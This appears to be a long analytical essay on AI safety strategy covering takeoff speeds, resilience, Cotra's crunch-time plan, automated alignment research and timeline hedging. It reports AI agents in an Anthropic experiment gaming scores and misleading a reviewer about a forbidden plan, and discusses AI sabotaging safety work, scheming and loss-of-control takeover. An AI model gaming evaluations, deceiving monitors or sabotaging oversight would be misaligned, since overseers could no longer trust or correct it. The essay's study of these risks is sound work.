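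Shah and colleagues also think progress could accelerate sharply once AI automates research. In their simple model, AI that does its own research can improve at an ever-increasing rate if doubling research effort eventually more than doubles software efficiency. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down. The best data come from computer chess, where doubling effort raises efficiency by 0.83 doublings, with a standard error of 0.15. For the other fields studied, the median estimate is above one doubling, but the data are too uncertain to show whether progress would accelerate. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should prepare for acceleration by having AI do more of the safety work.

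Their most important assumption here is approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If so, developers can test their protections on each generation of models and correct mistaken assumptions. They can also concentrate on capabilities that might emerge over the next several increases in scale, and address the problems of far more powerful systems later.

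Shah and colleagues support this with evidence from other technologies, where large jumps have been rare, and from AI itself. Researchers have forecast scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Particular skills are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. This is reasonable evidence against a large general jump under the methods in use by early 2025. It is weaker evidence about a new method, and the authors say they would have to rethink their plan if one replaced the current approach.

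DeepMind assumes that progress is continuous relative to computing power, data and research effort, not relative to time, so its assumption could be correct even if warning time fell below repair time. Shah and colleagues mainly use gradual progress to improve assurance, by testing protections on each generation of AI systems before the next one arrives. They don't propose waiting for severe harms and learning from them.

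### The state of resilience work

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues find little evidence of how well resilience measures work against AI, and note that preparedness varies widely between regions. They also explain why there is too little investment. A company might, for example, bear the whole cost of better disease detection but receive only a small part of the benefit.

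Funding for resilience is small compared with spending on AI itself. Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge will go to AI resilience. More specific commitments include $50 million from OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic and up to £4 million from the UK AI Security Institute. The two companies' commitments total less than 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

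It is also hard to say how much resilience would be enough. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock and its ability to adapt over the longer term. When they tried this on Australia, they found gaps worth filling, such as stockpiles for health emergencies. But they had no standard for adequate resilience, so they couldn't tell whether the country was well enough prepared. A safety case, by contrast, at least has to state what level of risk is acceptable.

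The *Singapore Consensus* observes that resilience benefits from repeated attempts but that society gets few of them. It therefore says governments and companies should treat their response to current AI cyberthreats as preparation for the next generation of threats. This is sensible, but it works only if they have enough time to apply what they learn before those threats arrive.

### Resilience to loss of control

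Most resilience work concerns misuse and accidents. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, extends it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. He distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Since no response plan would work in the impossible cases, he wants safeguards built in advance so that fewer of them can occur. Robots might need regular cryptographic permission from human-controlled equipment to keep working, and power stations might keep physical shutdown controls that nobody could bypass over a network. These safeguards rely on physical and mathematical limits that should constrain even a superintelligence.

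Stopping an AI system that had spread widely could itself do enormous harm. It might mean shutting down data centres, communications or electricity, affecting food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to act if their countries can survive the shutdown, so he recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power. Responders would also have to remove any hidden copies of the system before restoring the infrastructure, or the system could start up again.

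He proposes different responses for accidents and for systems that deliberately resist control. If many AI systems begin to interact harmfully, automatic circuit breakers could disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. If a system adapts to the response, officials would authorise increasingly severe measures and keep them in place until they were confident the threat had gone.

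This answers part of MIRI's argument that resilience could do little against a superintelligence. If defenders close the most reliable routes to a takeover, the AI has to use riskier ones, and it may decide not to try. But the AI could still manipulate people, as Gruetzemacher accepts, and it needs only one route to work. He doesn't discuss how people would detect and verify a loss of control, which largely determines whether they could respond in time.

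He calls resilience measures "politically tractable and immediately actionable". That seems fair for emergency food supplies, but much less so for hardware controls on every robot, which would require cooperation between countries.

### What industry would leave undone

A gradual takeoff would also change which work is neglected. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that if takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will appear in commercially important systems before they become catastrophic, so companies will work on them for their own reasons. If takeoff is fast, the danger may never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, and people already worried about extinction will have to do most of the research.

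He therefore thinks that under a slow takeoff, safety researchers should predict what industry will fail to do and concentrate on that. For example, developers will naturally use their current models to help evaluate new ones. Researchers don't need to invent the simple version of this method, but they might work out where it will stop being reliable.

This argument supports resilience to some extent. Companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable but receive only a small share of the benefits of a more resilient society. They also have weak incentives to prevent rare disasters that mainly harm other people, so part of assurance would remain neglected too. Industry may also leave more undone than Shlegeris expected. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that market incentives were not enough to prevent some prominent recent incidents, even though researchers had predicted incidents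 of those kinds and had known for years how to mitigate them.

One reader replied to Shlegeris that the research might take longer than even a slow takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years and the research needs eleven, hiring more people late in the takeoff may not help, because some parts of research take time however many people work on them. Scientists have to gather evidence and refine their arguments, and then every developer with a sufficiently powerful computer has to understand and apply the results. The reader noted that evolution and plate tectonics took decades to become widely accepted.

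Another reader answered that bias in machine learning had become a mainstream concern in roughly five years. The first replied that agreeing about a problem is much easier than establishing reliable practices that everyone follows, as bridge builders have done. That seems right, and it is a good reason to start slow research early whatever the takeoff speed. It is a weaker objection to resilience work, since a hospital can install backup power without a theory of alignment. But resilience measures can also take decades to spread, as measures against smoking did.

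### Getting used to danger

Gradual change might also make people less careful. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture", in which society comes to depend on AI in one sector after another, people lose the skills to manage without it, and oversight weakens over years. Bernardi and colleagues explain how something similar could happen without anyone intending harm. A company or ministry gives a decision to an AI system because it seems more efficient, and each choice looks reasonable by itself. There may be no obvious failure to prompt a response.

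Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.1% and rises by half every year. After ten years it will be nearly 6%. People who compare each year only with the previous one may never see a change large enough to alarm them.

One remedy is to decide in advance what level of danger will require action. Google DeepMind, for example, sets capability thresholds at which it considers additional protections. Automatic circuit breakers go further, because they don't depend on anyone feeling alarmed at the time. Both work best when people can measure the danger. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that researchers still need to develop even basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and the gradual loss of human skill or authority may be even harder to measure. An organisation can also raise its own thresholds once it has grown comfortable with the risk.

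### Stronger systems and older defences

Defences that work against weak systems may fail against strong ones. Bowman expects his own plan to fail in this way once models become much better than humans at reasoning about AI safety, because they could get around the checks in ways that no human tester had considered. He hopes that by then developers will have AI systems that can do research roughly as well as humans and help build better protections.

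Shah and colleagues similarly propose that each generation of aligned AI could help to align the next. They point out that this works only if the AI is aligned. Monitoring and restricted access may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they don't make it do its best on safety research, and humans may struggle to tell whether it has sabotaged the work. The plan therefore needs good assurance for the first AIs that do alignment research, and enough time to use their help before much stronger systems arrive.

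Some forms of resilience should last longer than others. A filter that recognises last year's cyberattacks may miss new ones, but a backup generator keeps a hospital running no matter how attackers cut the power. The generator will help much less, though, if stronger attackers can keep the power off until the fuel runs out.

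## What to do before crunch time and what to leave until then

Bowman and Google DeepMind both expect AI to do a growing share of safety research. If it can, people should leave some work until AI can do it faster, and spend the time before then on other things. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described a plan in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that divides the work this way between the years before crunch time and crunch time itself.

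### Cotra's plan

The plan starts with noticing when crunch time begins. Cotra thinks that once AI has automated AI research, a decade or more of expected progress could take a year or two, or even six months. The company involved would see this first and might keep it secret. She therefore wants AI companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they have released a new model. Benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, so she would also track how much of a company's code AI both writes and reviews. As long as humans review everything, they limit how fast research can go. The clearest evidence would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but it would come late.

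Cotra would rather companies published this information than gave it only to a government agency, because a few dozen officials would struggle to interpret it and then persuade everyone else. Forethought suggests agreeing in advance on what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance might look too small to justify an alarm.

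Once the alarm has sounded, companies would redirect as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from it. AI systems could work on alignment, find and patch software flaws before attackers exploited them, and help detect new pathogens and develop treatments. Cotra sees this as a partial pause. Companies could choose any point between a full race, in which nearly all AI labour goes into making better AI, and a complete halt, in which none does. She would prefer the transition to superintelligence to take ten or twenty years instead of one. Unlike MIRI, she might accept somewhat more capable AI along the way if it was much better at something like biodefence and people could still control it.

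Before crunch time, people would concentrate on whatever AI will be least able to do quickly during it. Cotra's examples are physical infrastructure, such as stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment, and political consensus. AI could help work out the details of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down and spend computing power on protection. But she thinks people would need to discuss the idea for years before leaders seriously considered it.

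Funders would need to prepare too. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on human salaries, and Cotra thinks most of it might eventually go on AI labour instead. That could mean spending billions of dollars very quickly, but a junior employee there usually proposes a grant and several layers of staff then consider it. By then the price of computing power might have risen sharply, or the leading company might have stopped selling access to its best models. Cotra suggests hedging against a price rise by holding shares in chip companies, or by buying chips and renting them out until the funder needs them.

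### Which work gains from an early start

An earlier version of Cotra's advice appears in Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which compares the value of the same work done at different times. Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers poorly, so they may prepare for the wrong one, choose the wrong approach or do something that others would have done anyway.

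Ord also gives reasons to act early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner somebody corrects its course, the less effort it wastes. Self-improvement, such as training people or making an organisation more efficient, brings benefits for longer the earlier it happens. Growth through investment or recruitment provides more labour later. Some projects also have serial depth, meaning that their stages have to follow one another, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure how much serial depth matters, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

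He guessed that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it too early, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. But he made these guesses expecting most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 years away, because expert surveys at the time gave median dates of 2040 or 2050 for roughly human-level AI.

By Ord's reasoning, someone who expects crunch time in three years should do more direct work and less recruitment than he recommended in 2014. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes nearly a hundred times larger in 25 years, but doesn't double in three. Nearsightedness also matters less on the shorter timeline, because researchers can already study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones.

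Cotra's plan gives a new reason to wait. Ord mainly expected later work to be better aimed, while Cotra expects there to be vastly more of it. In Forethought's example, if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, money spent on searching for drugs by hand today will make a difference only until that AI arrives.

Forethought also explains when waiting fails. Some dangers arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the more capable AI that could have helped others remove it from power. Some opportunities also disappear. The United States and China might each promise now to share power if they win the race to superintelligence, since each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one had won, it would have no reason to make that promise. Treaty negotiations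 can also take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much.

### The value of time during takeoff

One argument for OpenAI's strategy is that a month during a slow takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Legislators tend to respond to technologies that already exist, and the public learns to cope with AI partly by using it. On this view, it might be worth reaching takeoff sooner if that made it last longer.

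One reader of this argument estimated that pausing AI development for six months now would lose about three months later, because a compute overhang would build up in the meantime. If so, the pause would do net harm only if a month during takeoff were worth more than two months today. Some research would easily exceed that threshold if Ord is right in guessing that it is worth over ten times as much later, but a vaccine stockpile would not, because it gains little from waiting.

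Another reader pointed out that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, since takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. That seems right, so the argument is a better reason to save money and effort for takeoff than to hurry towards it.

### How much work AI could do

A reply to MIRI's *The Problem* estimates how much alignment research AI could do at this stage. It assumes AI systems that are somewhat better than the top human experts at most kinds of computer-based research, and aligned well enough to try hard even when humans can't easily check their work. Together they do the equivalent of 3 million years of human labour each year, with each copy working about 50 times as fast as a person. The company that owns them devotes a fifth of its resources to alignment.

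At that speed, 60,000 copies would run at once, with 12,000 of them working on alignment. In two months, each would do just over eight years of work, for a total of about 100,000 years. The reply rounds this to eight years of work by 10,000 top experts. Six months would provide 25 years of work by the same number of people. If the AI systems then became five times as productive, another two months would add more than 40 years.

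The reply describes its error bars as very wide. Its result also depends on the share of labour that goes to alignment, as the table shows. The lowest share comes from a scenario Cotra fears, in which a company has the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people but puts only 100 of them on safety.

| Share of AI labour spent on alignment | Work done in two months | Work done in six months |
|---|---|---|
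| 20% | 100,000 years | 300,000 years |
| 1% | 5,000 years | 15,000 years |
| 0.1% | 500 years | 1,500 years |

Even the smallest of these figures is large, but for several reasons a year of AI labour may contribute much less to safety than a year of work by a good human researcher.

### Serial steps and slow experiments

Deep theoretical problems often require several insights, each depending on the one before. Cotra points out that if 100 AI systems work on such a problem, one finds the first insight, and then all of them have to start looking for the second. Adding more copies shortens each search but doesn't remove any of the steps. Running each copy faster helps more. At 50 times human speed, a chain of reasoning that would take a person eight years takes about two months.

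Waiting for experiments can cancel most of that gain. Suppose a research programme would take humans eight years, six spent thinking and two waiting for experiments to finish. If AI thinks 50 times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, the programme still takes a little over two years, which is less than a fourfold speedup. Better planning might cut the waiting to six months, but the whole programme would still take more than seven months. The reply accepts that its AI researchers would have fairly little computing power for each year of their work, which would limit their experiments further. Purely theoretical work would be affected less.

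Resilience work has its own slow steps. Factories have to make the protective equipment that AI designs, and Cotra expects American and Chinese officials to want to meet in person before they ratify an agreement, however good the AI's draft is.

### Whether people could trust the work

A misaligned AI would have reason to do alignment research badly, because good research might expose it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that AI could more easily help with other problems, such as biodefence. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon would also have reason to sabotage biodefence, or anything else that made a takeover harder. The risk of sabotage therefore applies to AI work on resilience as much as to AI work on assurance.

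Research done by AI could also mislead people without any sabotage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment involves many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Errors in this work would go unnoticed, and people might combine the results into a safety assessment that was convincing but badly mistaken. The researchers expect the problem to be worse with AI research than with human research. Developers train AI to satisfy human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistake or rely on arguments that no human can evaluate.

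Their last reason is that AI systems with the same weights and training are likely to make the same errors. If ten reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, independently of one another, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they are ten copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance could be close to 20%. The 12,000 copies in the earlier calculation may therefore do the work of 600,000 researchers but provide far fewer independent checks.

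Having humans check everything would be slow. If every 100 hours of AI work required one hour of checking, it would take about 6,000 people working full time to check 100,000 years of research in two months. Cotra describes a dilemma in which developers either check so thoroughly that they lose most of the speed, or check less and risk giving AI the opportunity to take over. She is fairly optimistic that developers could get useful work from early systems by restricting and monitoring them, even without knowing that they were aligned.

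### What else has to go right

Cotra thinks crunch time would need to last at least six months to a year, even without a deliberate slowdown. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice in time to redirect anything. Her plan is therefore unsuitable for the fastest takeoffs, which worry MIRI most.

AI would also have to be good at more than AI research. Today's models are best at tasks such as coding, where developers can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded and train on the result. Training a model to run a year-long project involving thousands of people is much harder. Cotra expects AI to be helpful early on with alignment research that resembles ordinary machine learning, but perhaps much less helpful with moral philosophy, negotiation or policy. In the worst case, it might be brilliant at improving AI and poor at everything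 else until one of its improvements suddenly produced superintelligence. But she thinks that in most cases developers could use AI's skill at AI research to improve its weaker skills.

Finally, companies would have to redirect the labour, and Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail at this step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they will use AI for safety research. But when she spoke, she saw no real figures in their plans for how much AI or human labour they would move to safety at crunch time. A company that moved most of its labour would risk losing its lead.

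An agreement between companies to use, say, half their computing power for safety might break competition law. A government could require this instead, but regulators would have to decide which research counted as safety research, and Cotra doubts that they have the expertise. She hopes companies will increase the share gradually before crunch time, because a large corporation would find it hard to change its priorities suddenly.

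### Anthropic's automated researchers

By 2026, researchers could test parts of this plan. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias in other models with little human help. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

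*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader test from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The test covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. The agents read the research literature, proposed and tried training methods, and shared their results. Each attempt could use one GPU for about 30 minutes, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

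Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. They combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and a separate AI monitor read their code before they ran it. To check whether the improvements were real, the researchers tested the models on another benchmark the agents had never seen and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

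The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The improvements carried over to the unseen benchmark in every case, to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all the simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic highlights the result for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and proposals from six researchers closed an average of 20%. Anthropic puts the agents only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI figure came from the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct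 comparison. As a more direct test, they gave some agents a human idea to start from, which did not improve the agents' results.

Another experiment came closer to what Cotra's plan requires, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But the two models were close in general ability, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

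This is good evidence that AI can already do useful alignment research when researchers know what failure they are looking for and can measure it easily. It is much weaker evidence about the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, for which nobody has a reliable measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

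The researchers found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The cheating didn't affect the main results, and the agents often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, but a more capable model trying to avoid detection might not reveal its own. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is a concern for a plan that would use thousands of agents.

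### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that developers accept to make AI safe. This tax could rise during crunch time because AI may speed up capability research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues give one reason to expect this. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took half an hour, but some of the most serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. At three days per experiment, five agents would need three months to complete 150 experiments.

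A simple example shows how the tax could grow. If each new generation of AI requires four years of capability research and one year of safety research, the company can keep up by spending 20% of its labour on safety.

| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of safety research | Share of labour that safety needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 20% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 33% |
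| 10 times | 2 times | 56% |

In the last case, a company that still spent only 20% would finish the safety work for one generation in the time it took to build five. It could catch up by slowing capability research, but then the tax would be a delay instead of extra spending.

In the discussion of *The Problem*, a defender of MIRI's position argued that AI progress will permanently favour capabilities over safety. Better AI helps build better AI, but he saw no comparable feedback loop for safety, and he thought only something like a pause would give safety an advantage. The researcher who made the labour estimate replied that if the first human-level AI researchers were well aligned, 20% of their effort would probably be enough, unless takeoff was very fast or alignment very difficult. The main difficulty would then be aligning those first systems. The defender thought this reply came close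 to assuming the conclusion.

He had a point, because the labour estimate assumes AI that already tries hard on work nobody can check. Its author was not certain of this, and put the chance that AI would avoid scheming (secretly working against its developers) until after it had surpassed top human experts at about 60%. He expected some other paths to work out too, but gave only perhaps a 35% chance that AI would avoid scheming for that long and that people would also have enough time to hand over alignment research successfully.

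People can try to lower the tax before crunch time. Chen and colleagues suggest developing ways to turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a reliable test, and training models to predict which long experiments are worth running. Forethought recommends collecting specialised data and preparing well-defined questions so that AI becomes useful sooner. If AI did 3 million years of labour a year and a fifth of it went to alignment, each additional month of useful work would add 50,000 years of alignment research.

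### What the plan postpones

If Cotra is right, much of today's assurance work can wait. AI may soon be able to test thousands of training methods for fixing known failures, so developers could leave the search for better ones to it. Much resilience work, including finding flaws in old software and designing new treatments, can wait for the same reason. AI labour is already cheap where it works well. In the August 2026 test, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPUs, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

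A funder that waits still takes a risk. If each of Cotra's four conditions (a long enough window, broad skills, trustworthy work and redirected labour) had an independent 70% chance of holding, there would be only about a 24% chance that all four held. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if money bought at least four times as much useful work during crunch time as it does today. That seems quite likely for problems where progress is well measured, but much less clear for problems where nobody can tell good work from bad, because the extra work could have little value or even do harm.

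Cotra's plan relies on assurance work that can't wait until crunch time. Before developers hand alignment research over to AIs, they need ways to detect sabotage, restrict what the AIs can do and test whether their results hold up. People have to build those tests without much help from the AIs being checked, or they will have to trust those AIs' work on the tests too. The plan makes this work more urgent, especially if crunch time might come soon.

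People also can't postpone resilience projects that take longer than crunch time is likely to last. AI might design a vaccine in a week, but if the factory to make it takes three years to build and crunch time lasts one, somebody has to start building it at least two years before crunch time begins.

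## Whether to bet on one scenario or spread effort across them

Nobody knows when crunch time will begin or how long it will last, so people have to choose safety work without knowing which scenario they are preparing for. They can bet on one scenario or spread their effort across several. Extra effort may make more difference in a less likely scenario, so the most likely one doesn't automatically deserve the most work.

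### Why fast takeoffs may deserve extra work

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, even though they thought a slow takeoff would be much safer. They expected a slow takeoff to draw a huge safety effort, so one more researcher today would add little to it. The total effort would be smaller in a fast takeoff, so an extra researcher would matter much more.

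In a series on research priorities, Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling then adds about the same benefit, so an extra year of work is worth half as much once the total has doubled. If researchers do 1,000 years of work in a fast takeoff and 100,000 in a slow one, one more year is worth 100 times as much in the fast takeoff. Even if the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, a year spent preparing for it does about 11 times as much good on average as a year spent preparing for a slow one.

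One reader asked whether this depends on how hard alignment is. If the problem needs far more work than a fast takeoff allows, an extra year may achieve nothing in that scenario. The reply was that the objection calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody has a robust estimate of the difficulty. That is reasonable for someone who is unsure, but MIRI thinks the work could take generations, so it has little reason to accept the 2014 advice.

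Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warned against taking a fast takeoff for granted when choosing a strategy, because the strategy may affect how likely one is. Their example was AI that copies the structure of the brain. People would struggle to understand and control such a system, which would be especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. But the system might also struggle to redesign itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would overlook this benefit.

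Preparing for one scenario can make that scenario more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, and that the chance of a good outcome is 40% if takeoff is fast and 70% if it is slow. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 64%. Now suppose a research programme publicises self-improving AI and this raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 25%. To keep the overall chance at 64%, the programme has to raise the chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff from 40% to 46%. An AI company that races because it expects powerful AI soon can make the same mistake, since its own work may make powerful AI arrive sooner.

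### Forethought's estimates

People often argue for betting on short timelines because, if timelines are short, the danger of an AI takeover is greater and fewer people will have worked on it. In a January 2026 note, Forethought argues that this reasoning leaves out part of the calculation. It compares worlds in which developers fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China might, and other companies may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's.

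For work that aims to prevent a takeover, Forethought calculates leverage by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of the future if no takeover happens. That value matters because avoiding a takeover achieves less if a dictator then rules the world. To estimate the value, the note's two authors each guessed four probabilities for each scenario and multiplied them. The table gives their guesses for 2027 and 2035, all of which assume that AI does not take over.

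| Chance of | First author, 2027 | First author, 2035 | Second author, 2027 | Second author, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
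| All four | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The authors' guesses about how good the future is likely to be differ by a factor of nearly five, but leverage depends on the ratio between scenarios, where their guesses are closer. The future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by the first set of guesses, and 54% more by the second. Forethought summarises this as 30 to 50%. It attributes the lower value of short timelines mainly to concentration of power, although the third row contributes more to the difference than the first. For 2045 the totals fall to 14% and 4.3%, largely because the authors expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

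Suppose somebody could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline. If the future is worth 100 units on the 2027 timeline, it is worth 130 to 150 on the 2035 one, so this reduction is worth 1.3 to 1.5 units. If the person thought the two timelines equally likely, they would have to reduce the risk on the 2027 timeline by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points to do more good there. If they thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, they would have to reduce it by more than 2.6 to 3 points.

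Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well reach the 1.5-point threshold, so they should focus on short timelines. Funders probably can't reach it, because new projects need time to hire and train people before they can use tens of billions of dollars well. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, when they may also be able to pay for AI labour. Their resources could grow in the meantime, roughly doubling in eight years at 10% a year or growing sixfold at 25%.

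Those growth rates come from the effective altruism movement's past, which is an imperfect guide. According to the footnotes to Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a forum version of the note, the movement had $46 billion committed by 2021, but $16.5 billion of it came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following year. Funders can also focus on 2035 and still spend money now. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled funders' spending and tentatively concluded that they should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with at most 3% at the time.

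For work that would improve the future if AI does not take over, such as preventing coups, Forethought instead tentatively recommends focusing on timelines of ten years or more. Such work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought considers more likely on long timelines. The distinction between this work and preventing takeover doesn't exactly match the one between resilience and assurance. Better computer security, for example, could help prevent both takeovers and coups. But long timelines probably increase the value of strengthening courts and elections against a coup more than the value of testing next year's models.

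These estimates are very rough. The authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put short timelines first. If the first author had guessed 50% instead of 65% for good enough values in 2035, 2035 would have lost its advantage over 2027. Both authors had expected long timelines to come out best until they thought harder about China's influence. They consider the method more important than the results, and it improves on comparing only how much risk people could remove. The advice to direct workers has become harder to follow, because the end of 2027 was nearly two years away when Forethought published the note and is now much closer.

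### Ord's case for a mix of work

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should adopt neither short nor long timelines, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and many of them are very uncertain themselves. In March 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. On that forecast, a plan suited only to the most likely term would have about a one-in-three chance of matching when such AI arrives.

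Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved in both directions. A few years earlier, his median date for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was 2027. By March 2026 his median for expert-level AI was 2030, and by that autumn he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. These milestones differ, but anyone who planned around his latest date would have had to keep changing plans. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

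Ord warns policymakers against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick a convenient date because experts consider it possible. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't assume that it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which will probably happen only when it is too late for most responses.

He recommends hedging instead, by putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may do too much and be betting on an early arrival, although he admits that it is hard to see everything they are working on.

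A mix of work should also include projects that take years, even though they might finish too late. By 2035, the leading companies and the core technology might be different, and China's chip industry might have caught up. Ord therefore advises against relying too heavily on the details of today's world, or on warnings that would discredit those who gave them if AI took longer. Much of this advice concerns the whole community, so an individual can still specialise in short timelines if enough others prepare for long ones.

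In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one reader accepted its wide distribution over timelines but thought most people should still focus on short ones. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also argued that people can target their work better when the world still resembles today's, and that work for short timelines usually remains useful on long ones, more so than the reverse. This last claim seems right for a tool that monitors AI agents, which developers could keep improving if they had longer. It is less clear for a political campaign that stakes its credibility on a date.

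Another reader denied that the AI safety community was hedging well. He said that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never asked how to solve them on short timelines, and that too few people were trying to make timelines longer. His second complaint, like the 2014 warning, implies that people can influence how fast AI develops as well as predict it.

### What low-regret lists leave out

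Another way to handle uncertainty is to look for measures that are worthwhile in any scenario. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research, which would include deliberately slowing it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a shorter version of that response.

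They were not certain that pacing would be worth its costs, so they looked for measures that met five criteria:

- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They do as little as possible to slow the spread of existing AI, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks turn out to be unlikely.
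- They don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

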